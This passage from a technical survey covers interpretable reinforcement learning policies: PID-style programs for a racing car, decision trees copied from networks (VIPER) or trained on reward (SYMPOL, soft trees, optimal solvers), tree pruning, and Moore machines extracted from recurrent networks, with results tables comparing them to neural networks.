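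The acceleration program for CG-Speedway-1 has the same form, with higher targets (0.64 and 0.60) and a test ten times narrower. Its integral coefficient is 5.02, compared with 0.01 for Aalborg. When the engine speed stays 0.02 below the target, the integral term contributes about 0.50 and the proportional term only 0.02, whereas on Aalborg the proportional term accounted for nearly all of the output. Readers can see this difference by comparing the two programs, but they can't learn the reason for it from the programs alone.

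### How well the program drives

Verma and colleagues compared the program with the network and with four weakened versions of their method. Lap times are averages over a three-lap race, and rewards are averages per time step.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1: lap | Reward | Aalborg: lap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
| Program from the full method | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
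| Program without any "if" | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| Search without the network | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | timed out | – |
| Search without added histories | timed out | – | timed out | – |
| Search without the sketch | timed out | – | timed out | – |

"Timed out" means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race. On CG-Speedway-1 the program takes 13% longer per lap than the network and collects 3% less reward. On Aalborg it takes 45% longer and collects 23% less. The performance lost by using a readable program therefore depends heavily on the track, even with the same car, sensors and sketch.

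Verma and colleagues don't report how often the program and the network act alike, but their steering figures suggest large differences. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering values was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program. On Aalborg, it was 0.90 for the network and 0.25 for the program. They present this as a measure of smoothness, but it measures how widely the values spread, so a driver who turned the wheel slowly from one side to the other would also score badly. However, their plot of part of a race also shows the program steering much more gently than the network. This difference is harmless, and may be an improvement, if the program replaces the network, but a program used as a surrogate would mislead readers into expecting gentle steering from a network that steers erratically.

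The program also coped better with faulty sensors. Verma and colleagues blocked the TrackPos and RPM sensors at random, choosing those two because the program depends on them. With a 50% chance of blocking, the network crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 71 metres on Aalborg, while the program drove 1,976 and 1,477 metres. At 90%, the program drove only 200 and 287 metres, and the network about 20 on each track. Both controllers failed, though the program failed much later, and its 1,477 metres on Aalborg is little more than half a lap.

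The program finished four tracks that neither it nor the network had trained on, while the network crashed on them. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) later re-examined this result.

### What the search could not do without

The failure without added histories is the problem of behaviour cloning again, since the record then covers only the network's own laps.

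The search failed without the sketch, which shows how much the researchers contributed by choosing it. Verma and colleagues explain that the full language contains so many programs that a search is extremely unlikely to find a good one. Choosing PID controllers in advance made the search feasible and gave the result a form that engineers already understand. For a task with no such well-known controller, someone would first have to find another suitable sketch.

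Removing the "if" made little difference. Laps were 0.04 seconds slower on CG-Speedway-1 and about six seconds slower on Aalborg, which fits the suspicion that the car is rarely close enough to the centre line to pass the test. The algorithm favours programs with fewer ifs, so it should have chosen the simpler one for CG-Speedway-1 if the full search had found it. A reader of the published program could easily mistake the centre-line test for an important part of the driving.

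### What Verma and colleagues proved

Because the programs are short, Verma and colleagues could use standard verification software to prove statements about the programs' behavior on every possible input. They judged their neural network, which had three layers of 600 units, too large for the network verifiers of the time.

One proof shows that if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program is simple enough to check this roughly by hand. The derivative term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29. The proportional term can change by about 0.02, and switching between the two targets adds 0.16. The total is about 0.48, a third of which comes from the centre-line test. The guarantee is modest, since 0.49 is nearly half the accelerator's range. A similar proof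 for steering is stronger. If the car's position across the track has barely changed, the steering changes by less than 0.11.

Verma and colleagues also proved limits that hold for any readings within the normal range. Acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and steering stays below 101.08 in either direction. They call these bounds "not very useful" in TORCS, because the simulator clips both values to much narrower ranges. The steering limit corresponds to a car that jumps from one edge of the track to the other in a single step.

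None of these proofs shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a mathematical model of the car and the road in addition to the program.

### Readable by assertion

Verma and colleagues did not test whether people can understand the programs. They write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and call their policies human-readable by construction. They use the language and the sketch to define what is interpretable, so any program the search finds counts as interpretable.

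The accelerator program does well by Lipton's standard of simulatability, because someone with a calculator can work out its output from only six numbers: the last five engine speeds and the latest track position. Seeing what each term is for takes some knowledge of PID controllers. Verma and colleagues give no evidence on how many readers would understand the terms or predict the car's behaviour correctly.

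Their Mountain Car program is a good example of what careful reading can reveal. In ordinary notation, the printed version is:

```
if 0.2498 - position > 0 and 0.0035 - velocity < 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

Over most of the valley, this program pushes left when the car is moving right at a noticeable speed, and right when it is moving left. Because it pushes against the motion, the car would never get out and would score −200, but Verma and colleagues report scores of −108.06 and −143.86 for two versions of their search. Changing the second "<" to ">" brings the program close to the familiar rule of pushing with the motion, so the printed version probably contains a misprint. A reader who knows the valley can find the error in a few minutes, whereas finding one wrong sign among the weights of a network would be far harder.

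### When the teacher's policy does not fit the language

The program earned less reward than the network, perhaps because even the best program in the language is worse than the network, or because the search missed the best program. The Mountain Car scores show that the search can matter a great deal. The two versions used the same language and differed only in how they fitted the numbers. The version with a constraint solver scored −108.06 and the one with Bayesian optimisation scored −143.86, compared with −84.73 for the network.

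The closest imitation of a teacher may be a bad policy when the **representation gap**, the difference between what the teacher does and what the student's language can express, is large. Suppose a network avoids an obstacle by steering fully left (−1) in half of the cases and fully right (+1) in the other half, and the language allows only one constant steering value. The constant with the smallest average squared distance from the network is 0, which drives straight into the obstacle. Always steering fully left avoids the obstacle, although it raises the average squared distance from 1 to 2.

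In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the problem by changing the teacher during training. Their method, PROPEL, starts with a program and adds a small correction from a neural network to each of its actions. Gradient methods train the network while the program stays fixed. The combined policy then serves as the teacher for a new program, and the cycle repeats. Because the correction is small, the teacher stays fairly close to a policy the language can express.

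PROPEL was tested on five TORCS tracks, with 25 training runs on each. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash.

| Track | Neural network | Original program search | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.82 (24%) | 108.25 (24%) | 93.67 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.71 (28%) | 126.80 (28%) | 119.17 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.06 (40%) | 163.25 (40%) | 147.28 (12%) |
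| Ruudskogen | most runs crashed (68%) | most runs crashed (68%) | 124.58 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | most runs crashed (92%) | most runs crashed (92%) | 256.59 (16%) |

PROPEL removed about half of the original method's lap-time deficit on G-Track and a fifth to a quarter on E-Road and Aalborg. Verma, Le and colleagues print an acceleration program with the same two-branch form as the one from 2018, but its centre-line test is eleven times wider and its other numbers differ slightly. The original search had evidently not found the best program of this form.

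On the last two tracks, Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, most of the difference seems to come instead from PROPEL's safe starting point, a simple handwritten PID controller that was very slow but never crashed. When PROPEL started from a trained network, its programs crashed on both tracks as often as the network did.

### Learning a program without a teacher

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, removed the teacher. Their method trains many possible programs at once and gives each choice in the grammar a weight, such as whether to use a controller or another "if" at a given place. It also replaces the hard "if" with a blend:

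```
output = p * (then-branch) + (1 - p) * (else-branch)
```

p rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the test value increases, so gradient methods can adjust both the numbers and the weights according to reward. Finally, the method keeps the choice with the largest weight at each place and trains the resulting program further.

Qiu and Zhu compared this with the 2018 method, using the same language and blended ifs for both. On a simulated two-legged cheetah, the teacher network scored 14,627, the program that imitated it 3,569, and the program trained on reward 10,773. On a walking robot, the scores were 4,752, 3,672 and 5,178, so the program trained on reward beat the network. These are averages over only three runs, but the program trained on reward scored higher than the imitation on all eight tasks. Much of the 2018 method's drop in score therefore came from imitation, not the language. Qiu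 and Zhu also tried their own version of PROPEL and found no significant improvement over the 2018 method.

Imitation can go wrong, as it did in a maze task where a four-legged robot had to reach whichever of three goals the environment selected. The teacher network usually succeeded but reached one goal more reliably than the others. The imitating program exaggerated this bias and sometimes steered the robot towards the favoured goal when it was supposed to reach another.

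These programs are harder to read than the racing-car controller. In a blended "if", both branches usually affect the action, so a reader has to follow both. Each cheetah controller uses 108 numbers to calculate six joint forces from 17 readings. The maze program is shorter, with three branches that mix skills such as "walk up" and "walk left", but each skill is a neural network, so a reader can see when the robot will walk up but not how it moves its legs.

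Turning the blended ifs back into ordinary ones can reduce the reward sharply. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) applied Qiu and Zhu's method to a task in which the cheetah jumps hurdles, then kept only the main branches and made every test a strict yes or no. The average reward fell from 250 to −849, and further training raised it only to −444. Their own method reached 724. It penalises uncertainty about the program's structure during training, so little remains to discard at the end. Each average comes from three runs, and the older method's results varied widely. On a version of the maze task, the new method's reward was 220, compared with 363 for the blended program and −224 for the older method with strict tests.

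Hu and colleagues did not test whether people can understand the programs, and they describe such a study as important future work. Verma and colleagues had not tested this eight years earlier either.

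## Decision trees copied from a network or trained on reward

Decision trees have a simpler grammar than the racing-car programs. Every tree consists of tests that lead to actions, so researchers can search for one without first writing a sketch. They have compared trees copied from a network with trees trained on reward across a wide range of tasks.

### VIPER and its weights

The best-known copying method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It modifies DAgger, which treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad, even in states where either action would do. VIPER's main change is to give more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward.

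The weight is close to the measure I(s) described earlier. Q(s, a) is again the expected return after action a in state s, with the teacher choosing every later action. V(s), the expected return if the teacher also chooses the action in s, takes the place of the highest Q:

```
weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)
```

Suppose a state has two actions with values 10 and 9.9. The teacher takes the better one, so V is 10 and the weight is 0.1. In another state, the values are 10 and −50, so the weight is 60. A tree can choose either action in the first state and lose little value, but it has to choose the better action in the second.

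VIPER works as follows:

1. Run a batch of episodes, with the teacher acting in the first round and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Label each state in the batch with the teacher's action, and add the results to all the earlier examples.
3. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, choosing each example with a probability proportional to its weight. The second state above would turn up 600 times as often as the first.
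4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses the test that best separates the labels, then does the same within each branch.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the tree that performs best in a validation test.

Some teachers, such as networks trained with policy-gradient methods, output only a probability for each action and have no Q. Bastani and colleagues then use the logarithm of that probability as Q. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead weights states by the gap between the network's two highest action scores. For scores of 10, 9.9 and −50, that gap is 0.1, whereas VIPER's original formula gives 60.

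### From weighted mistakes to lost return

The reason for using V and Q is that they connect single mistakes to the return of a whole episode. Suppose a network would collect 100 on average. A tree takes over, and its first mistake lowers the total that the network could still reach to 97. A second mistake lowers it to 87. If the tree makes no more mistakes, it collects 87, so the two losses of 3 and 10 add up to the whole difference in return. Bastani and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

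```
J(network) − J(tree) = T × average of [V(s) − Q(s, tree's action)]
```

T is the number of steps, and the average is over the states the tree itself visits. VIPER needs DAgger's loop because the loop collects those states.

They also give an example in which the policy that agrees with the teacher more often earns less reward. In slightly simplified form, an agent starts in the middle of a long row of states. It can earn a reward of 99 near the left end, but only by stepping down at one state, or a reward of 98.5 at the right end. The teacher goes left and steps down. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in only that one state, but earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, yet earns only 0.5 less than the teacher.

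The formula above would identify the better policy, but VIPER's weights would not, because they treat every mistake in a state as the worst possible one. In this example, an impossible move ends the episode with no reward, so the weight is 99 in nearly every state and the policy with fewer disagreements still looks better. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in a state with action values of 10, 9.9 and −50. Its weight is 60, even if the tree's only mistake there is to choose the second action instead of the first, which loses just 0.1.

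Bastani and colleagues prove that if the best policy of the allowed form has a small weighted error on the collected states, their weighted version of DAgger finds a policy whose lost return is at most about T times that error. Here T is the number of steps in an episode. The bound for plain DAgger has an extra factor, the most return that one wrong action can lose. This factor can grow with T in tasks where one mistake can lose all later reward.

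The guarantee doesn't fully carry over to trees. The proof requires a learning algorithm that does nearly as well, over all the rounds, as the best single policy in hindsight. Algorithms with this property rely on a convex loss, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, and the loss for trees is not convex. Bastani and colleagues therefore use CART as a heuristic. CART is also greedy, meaning that it picks each test for its immediate benefit and never revises it. If one action is correct when two inputs are both high or both low, and another is correct when they differ, neither input is informative by itself, so testing either one first has little immediate benefit.

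### Perfect scores and large trees

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, using the positions and motion of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. The teacher network and a 769-node tree both won every game 21–0. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. On a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree lasted the maximum of 250 steps. On cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one test and two leaves reached the maximum score of 200. But for a simulated two-legged cheetah, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

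The main purpose of these trees was to make proofs easier. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated, at five randomly chosen states, how far the inputs could change before the tree's action might change. For toy Pong, the tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but when they tried to prove that it never loses, they found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They added a test at the top of the tree to handle this case, and then proved that the new tree never loses. For cart-pole, they used a simplified model of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. This tree had a perfect score but was not stable, meaning that it did not bring the pole back to rest. To prove stability near the upright position, they had to train another tree from a different teacher, with a formula in each leaf.

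Later comparisons suggest that the weights' large advantage on Pong may not be typical. Marton and colleagues copied the same kind of network into trees of depth at most 5, with and without the weights. On a 500-step version of cart-pole, VIPER scored 457 and the unweighted method 446. On LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the scores were −200 and −197.

### Can anyone read 769 nodes?

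The Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves. Printed with one line per node, it would fill about fifteen pages, and the cheetah tree would fill nearly 200. If the Pong tree is balanced, choosing an action takes only about nine comparisons. But to learn what the policy does when the ball is high and moving fast, a reader might have to collect dozens of leaves from different pages and work out what they have in common.

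The full Pong tree, with 769 nodes, scored 21 out of 21, only one point more than a tree with 127 nodes. The smaller tree is better for understanding the general strategy, but it is the wrong one to study if the larger tree is playing.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) produced even larger trees, with about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. Size is only a rough guide to readability, but few people would call trees this large readable. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents and limited each tree to a depth of 6, or at most 64 leaves, to keep it interpretable.

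Limiting the tree to a few levels is a simple remedy, but it widens the representation gap between teacher and student. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the problem in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* with a three-lane road 50 units long. The first lane gives 10% less reward than the others but has no potholes. In the other two, hitting a pothole subtracts 5 from the reward. A skilled teacher weaves between those two lanes to avoid the potholes. A shallow tree can't store all the pothole positions, so it hits some when it imitates the weaving. It would do better to stay in the first lane for a total reward of 45, but the teacher never demonstrates that.

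### Turning tests into actions

Topin and colleagues let the agent build the tree as it learns. They wrap the original problem in a larger one called an **Iterative Bounding MDP**, in which the agent observes only a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. These bounds start at 0 and 1 after rescaling. The agent can then either take an ordinary action or, for a small penalty, compare one variable with a threshold, which tightens that variable's bounds.

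In Mountain Car, suppose a rescaled velocity of 0.5 means the car is standing still. The agent starts with velocity bounds of 0 and 1 and checks whether velocity is at most 0.5. If so, the new bounds are 0 and 0.5, and the agent pushes left. Otherwise they are 0.5 and 1, and it pushes right. After each push, the bounds return to 0 and 1 and the process repeats.

Because the network's choices depend only on the bounds, they form a tree. To extract it, a program gives the network the starting bounds. If the network chooses a test, the program creates a node and repeats the process for both possible answers. If the network chooses an ordinary action, the program creates a leaf. The finished tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly. The penalty for each test favours small trees, and the designer can also set a maximum depth.

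VIPER and the new method both reached the best possible score on a production task in which some items require others. VIPER's trees had an average depth of about 6, compared with about 4 for the new method's. On the pothole road, without a depth limit, VIPER's trees averaged about 46.3 out of 50. The new method's scores ranged from 45.4 to 49.2, depending on which learning algorithm Topin and colleagues used. The lowest score came from trees with an average depth of 1, which suggests that the agent mostly stayed in the first lane.

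The wrapped problem can be hard to learn. At the start of each decision, every state looks the same, so the agent has to choose one first test for all of them. The value of that test depends on a state the agent can't see and on the tests it will choose later. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tried the method on classification tasks that had 16 data points and could be solved perfectly by a tree of depth 2. Neither of the two deep learning algorithms they tested consistently found the best tree. They traced most of the failure to approximating Q or the policy with neural networks. For classification, they could restate the problem so that nothing was hidden and then solve it exactly, but this doesn't extend to control tasks such as Mountain Car.

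### The best tree of a given size

For small problems, it is possible to find the best tree and prove that no better one exists. Vos and Verwer (2023) do this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a sum when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Their main variable, x(s, a), measures how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The solver maximises the total reward:

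```
maximise the sum over all s and a of x(s, a) × expected reward(s, a)
```

One set of constraints makes these frequencies consistent with the environment, so the agent can't leave a state more often than it enters or starts there. Another set makes the policy a tree by requiring exactly one test at each node and one action at each leaf. The frequency x(s, a) must then be zero unless the tree sends state s to a leaf with action a. While it runs, the solver also calculates an upper limit on what any tree of that size could achieve. When its best tree reaches that limit, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal for its size.

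Vos and Verwer compared their method with VIPER on 13 problems, using trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests. VIPER's teacher was an optimal policy, so a poor teacher can't explain any of its low scores. Here are six of the results, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 that of the best policy of any size:

| Problem | States | VIPER | Solver, two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
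| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Two-input "either but not both" rule | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Over the 13 problems, the solver's trees scored higher on eight, tied on three and scored lower on two. In eight problems, seven tests were enough for the trees to earn nearly as much return as the best policy of any size.

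In the frozen lake problem, the agent crosses slippery ice and has to avoid holes. On the largest lake, the teacher often went through the right-hand side, and VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But VIPER's tree was too simple to reach that side, so those leaves were wasted, and it had too few left to avoid the holes on the left. The solver's tree used its leaves for the parts of the lake the agent reached. The third row of the table shows the weakness of greedy tree learning, since neither input is useful by itself.

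Tic-tac-toe required more than 61,000 variables and 218,000 constraints, and the solver did not find a good tree within two hours. The method also needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, whereas VIPER can learn from a simulator. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* avoids this requirement by repeatedly refitting a tree in the direction that raises the return, but it does not prove that the resulting tree is optimal.

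Copying can also produce an unnecessarily large tree because the teacher made arbitrary choices. Many problems have several equally good policies, and some are much simpler than others. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) describes cases where a depth-2 tree can express an optimal policy, but an exact copy of the optimal policy that the standard tool Storm returns needs a tree deeper than 5.

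### Soft trees and what hardening destroys

Another way to train a tree on reward is to make its tests gradual during training. In a **soft tree**, each test gives a probability of taking one branch:

```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (weighted sum of all inputs − threshold)))
```

The number α controls how sharply the probability changes. Every leaf contributes to the action in proportion to the probability of reaching it, so gradient methods can adjust the whole tree. Silva, Killian and colleagues trained soft trees this way in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and report that the trees matched or beat neural networks on every task tested.

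A soft tree is hard to read for the same reason as a program with blended ifs, and also because each of its tests uses all the inputs. Silva and colleagues therefore harden the tree after training. In each test, they keep only the input with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. They then replace the gradual probability with a strict yes or no, and keep only the most likely action in each leaf.

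This can change a policy a great deal. Suppose a trained test is

```
0.9 × velocity + 0.8 × position > 0.1
```

Hardening removes position, which had nearly as much weight as velocity, and leaves "velocity > 0.11". When velocity is 0.05 and position is 0.5, the original sum is 0.445, so the answer to the original test is yes, but the answer to the hardened test is no.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) cites Silva and colleagues' work as evidence that hardening need not reduce performance. Most later evidence suggests that it does. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that the hardened tree can perform worse and no longer represent the model that was trained. Vos and Verwer left hardened trees out of their comparison because these trees did no better than random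 policies. In Marton and colleagues' experiments, hardening reduced the score on cart-pole from 500 to 128. Hu and colleagues found a similar drop with blended ifs. On DoorKey, a small grid puzzle in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, making the program strict cut its reward from 0.63 to 0.32.

### SYMPOL compared with copied trees

Marton and colleagues designed SYMPOL to avoid hardening. As mentioned earlier, it ignores the rounding step when it computes gradients. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every input, but it tests only the input with the highest score and always gives a strict yes or no. The policy is therefore an ordinary axis-aligned tree throughout training. A separate neural network estimates state values during training, but the finished policy doesn't need it. To keep training stable, SYMPOL collects more experience before each update as training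 goes on.

The table gives average returns over five training runs with five test episodes each. Higher returns are better, even when they are negative. The copied trees come from the unweighted, DAgger-like method. The last row gives the average number of nodes over the five tasks.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Copied, depth 5 | Copied, depth 8 | Soft tree | Hardened soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
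| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −205 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −124 | −221 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | −4 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 |
| Nodes | – | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | – | 16.5 |

On Mountain Car, copying does not reduce the score. On Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pole upright and hold it there, SYMPOL does far better than the copied trees, with about a sixth as many nodes as the deeper copied trees. Hardened soft trees are the smallest but score worst on all five tasks.

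Marton and colleagues also measured **information loss**, defined as the difference in score between the trained model and the tree that people read. On Pendulum, the network scored −169 in validation, and its depth-5 copy scored −1,251 in the final test. SYMPOL scored −305 in validation and −323 in the final test. Across the five tasks, the loss averaged about 3.4 standard deviations for the depth-5 copies, 3.1 for hardened soft trees and roughly zero for SYMPOL.

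SYMPOL loses almost no performance in conversion by design, because the model it trains is already the final tree. But the tree can still perform much worse than a network. On LunarLander, where a score of 200 counts as solving the task, SYMPOL scored −57 and the network scored 241, so SYMPOL never learned to land reliably.

Trees did better in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles where most tests in a tree only check whether an object is in a certain square. In one puzzle with randomly placed lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, the network 0.760 and VIPER's depth-5 tree 0.456.

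Another MiniGrid puzzle shows the practical benefit of a readable tree. The goal was always in the same corner during training, and SYMPOL solved the puzzle every time. But when Marton and colleagues read the tree, they saw that it only followed the wall and avoided lava, with no rule for finding the goal. They predicted that the agent would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and tests confirmed this. Networks failed in the same way, but the problem was not similarly visible in their weights. After training with random positions, SYMPOL produced a tree that recognised the goal and steered the agent to it.

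Results for copied trees vary a great deal between research teams, so a low score for one copied tree is weak evidence about trees in general. On DoorKey, Hu and colleagues' VIPER tree scored 0.55 and its teacher 0.97, while Marton and colleagues' VIPER trees scored about 0.96, the same as their network. On LunarLander, Hu and colleagues' VIPER tree scored 164, compared with −200 and −169 for Marton and colleagues' two versions. The size limits, teachers and inputs can all differ between studies. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* fits its DoorKey trees on two sets of inputs, one with positions relative to the agent and one with absolute coordinates.

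### Small policies that must exist

If every search for a small tree fails, it may be that no good small tree exists, or that the search methods are poor. For some mazes, *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* settles the question with a proof. In a maze with k box-shaped obstacles and d dimensions, some oblique tree expresses an optimal policy with a depth of at most

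```
a constant × (log k + 2^d)
```

The idea is easiest to see in two dimensions:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into straight lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, and each rectangle is either completely free or completely blocked.
2. Treat the points where lines cross as the stops on a route. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin prove that some shortest route goes from the starting point to a corner of its rectangle, then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal.
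3. Calculate the shortest distance from each corner to the goal.
4. Build a tree that first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then compares the total distance through each of the rectangle's four corners. These comparisons use weighted sums of the two coordinates, which is why the tree has to be oblique.

With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes about eight tests per direction, and comparing the corners takes a few more, so one action needs roughly 20 tests. But the same lines create about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree may need separate leaves for each. The theorem limits the tree's depth but not its total size. A person could follow any single decision, but the whole tree could have about a hundred times as many leaves as VIPER's Pong tree. The title's claim of no tradeoff therefore holds only if "interpretable"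 means that each path is short. The term 2^d also reaches 1,024 in ten dimensions.

In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) prove a similar result for programs with loops. Their grid worlds consist of regions that each allow only certain directions of movement, and a program lists the edges to aim for until the agent reaches a subgoal. In one example, the agent has to spiral inwards around the target. The program gives instructions for four diagonal lines and repeats them until the agent arrives, so it doesn't have to list every turn. Shabadi and colleagues prove that an optimal program always exists when the target is reachable, and they put an upper limit on its length. Both proofs assume a known map, so they don't show that an agent could learn such a policy by trial and error.

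### Pruning a large tree

A third option is to copy the network into a large tree and then cut it down. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of pruning them. The first limits the depth. The second stops splitting where nearly all the training examples have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, uses the tree's actual behaviour:

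1. Run the tree and count how often the agent passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Keep the change if the return stays above a set minimum. Otherwise, split the batch in half and test each half separately.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, count the visits again and continue until no more nodes can go.

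On a version of LunarLander with continuous engine control, the full tree had 1,024 leaves and averaged 236, about 90% of its teacher's score. A pruned tree with 32 leaves averaged 206, or 78% of the teacher's score. A depth-5 tree can also have up to 32 leaves, yet Marton and colleagues' depth-5 copies scored −197. The two experiments used different versions of the task and different teachers, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a small tree can land the spacecraft and that limiting depth from the start may be a bad way to find one. Pruning can keep a few long branches for difficult situations, which a strict depth limit would cut.

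The results were noisy. The 32-leaf tree's returns had a standard deviation of 91, and some trees with about 120 leaves averaged 137 to 155, well below the smaller tree's average. Pruning also can't recover performance lost in copying. On the two-legged cheetah, the tree scored 5,023 before pruning, compared with 8,898 for its teacher.

Because the method prunes branches based on return, the tree may agree less and less with the original network as pruning continues. This is acceptable if the tree will replace the network, but not if it is a surrogate meant to explain the network. The test episodes also have to include the situations that matter. If a branch handles an emergency that never occurs in those episodes, removing it doesn't reduce the return, so the method will prune it.

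## State machines for policies with memory

A decision tree chooses its action from the current observation alone, which works only if that observation contains everything the agent needs. Suppose the Mountain Car agent can see its position but not its velocity. At position −0.5 it should push right on one swing and left on the next. No test on position can distinguish these two cases, so the agent has to store information from one step to the next.

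The racing-car programs used a fixed window of five readings, which is enough to estimate a rate of change but can't retain a fact from before the window. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sees which side of an object to grasp and which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. The correct action is the same at every waiting step, but the robot must remember which of the four combinations it saw, which takes two bits of memory. After the grasp it needs one bit, for the slot, and after the placement it needs none. If the slot will be visible again before the placement, the robot doesn't need to remember it at all.

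Neural policies usually handle this with a **recurrent network**, which carries a vector of continuous numbers from step to step:

```
memory(t) = update(memory(t − 1), features of observation(t))
action(t) = choose(memory(t))
```

In the Atari networks described below, the vector has 32 numbers, all of which can change at every step. Even if only two bits matter, the network may spread them over the whole vector. Fitting a tree to the network's actions doesn't help, because the same observation can appear twice in the training data with different actions.

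### Moore machines

A **Moore machine** replaces the vector with a short list of possible states. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and a finite set of observation symbols. A table gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol, and each state has one action attached to it. At each step the machine reads a symbol, moves to the next state and takes that state's action. With velocity visible again, the Mountain Car rule looks like this:

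| State | Action | Next state if velocity ≥ 0 | Next state if velocity < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | push right | R | L |
| L | push left | R | L |

The two rows have the same next states, so the next state depends only on the observation. The machine therefore uses no memory, and it has two states only because a Moore machine needs at least one per action. If the two columns were the same instead, the agent would follow a fixed sequence of actions whatever it observed, which engineers call **open-loop** control. A reader can spot either pattern in a small table within seconds, but not in a network's weights.

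### Rounding a network's memory

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn a trained recurrent network into a Moore machine. Their main tool is the **quantised bottleneck**, a small network that compresses a vector into a code, rounds every number in the code to −1, 0 or +1, and then tries to reconstruct the original vector. The method works as follows:

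1. Train a recurrent policy in the usual way, run it, and record its observation features and memory vectors.
2. Train one bottleneck to reconstruct the features and another to reconstruct the memory.
3. Insert both into the network, so that features and memory have to pass through the rounded codes.
4. If the score drops, train the altered network further to match the original's action probabilities. Koul and colleagues found this more stable than matching only the chosen actions.
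5. Run the altered network and list every distinct memory code as a state and every distinct feature code as a symbol. Record in a table which state followed each pair of state and symbol.
6. Minimise the machine by merging states that the table gives no reason to keep apart, and merge symbols that have the same effect.

The rounding has no useful gradient, so Koul and colleagues use the straight-through trick that SYMPOL uses for trees. They also change the curve that squashes each number before rounding. The usual choice, tanh, is steep around zero, so few values stay close enough to zero to round to 0. They use

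```
φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)
```

The slope of this curve at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so a whole range of inputs ends up near zero.

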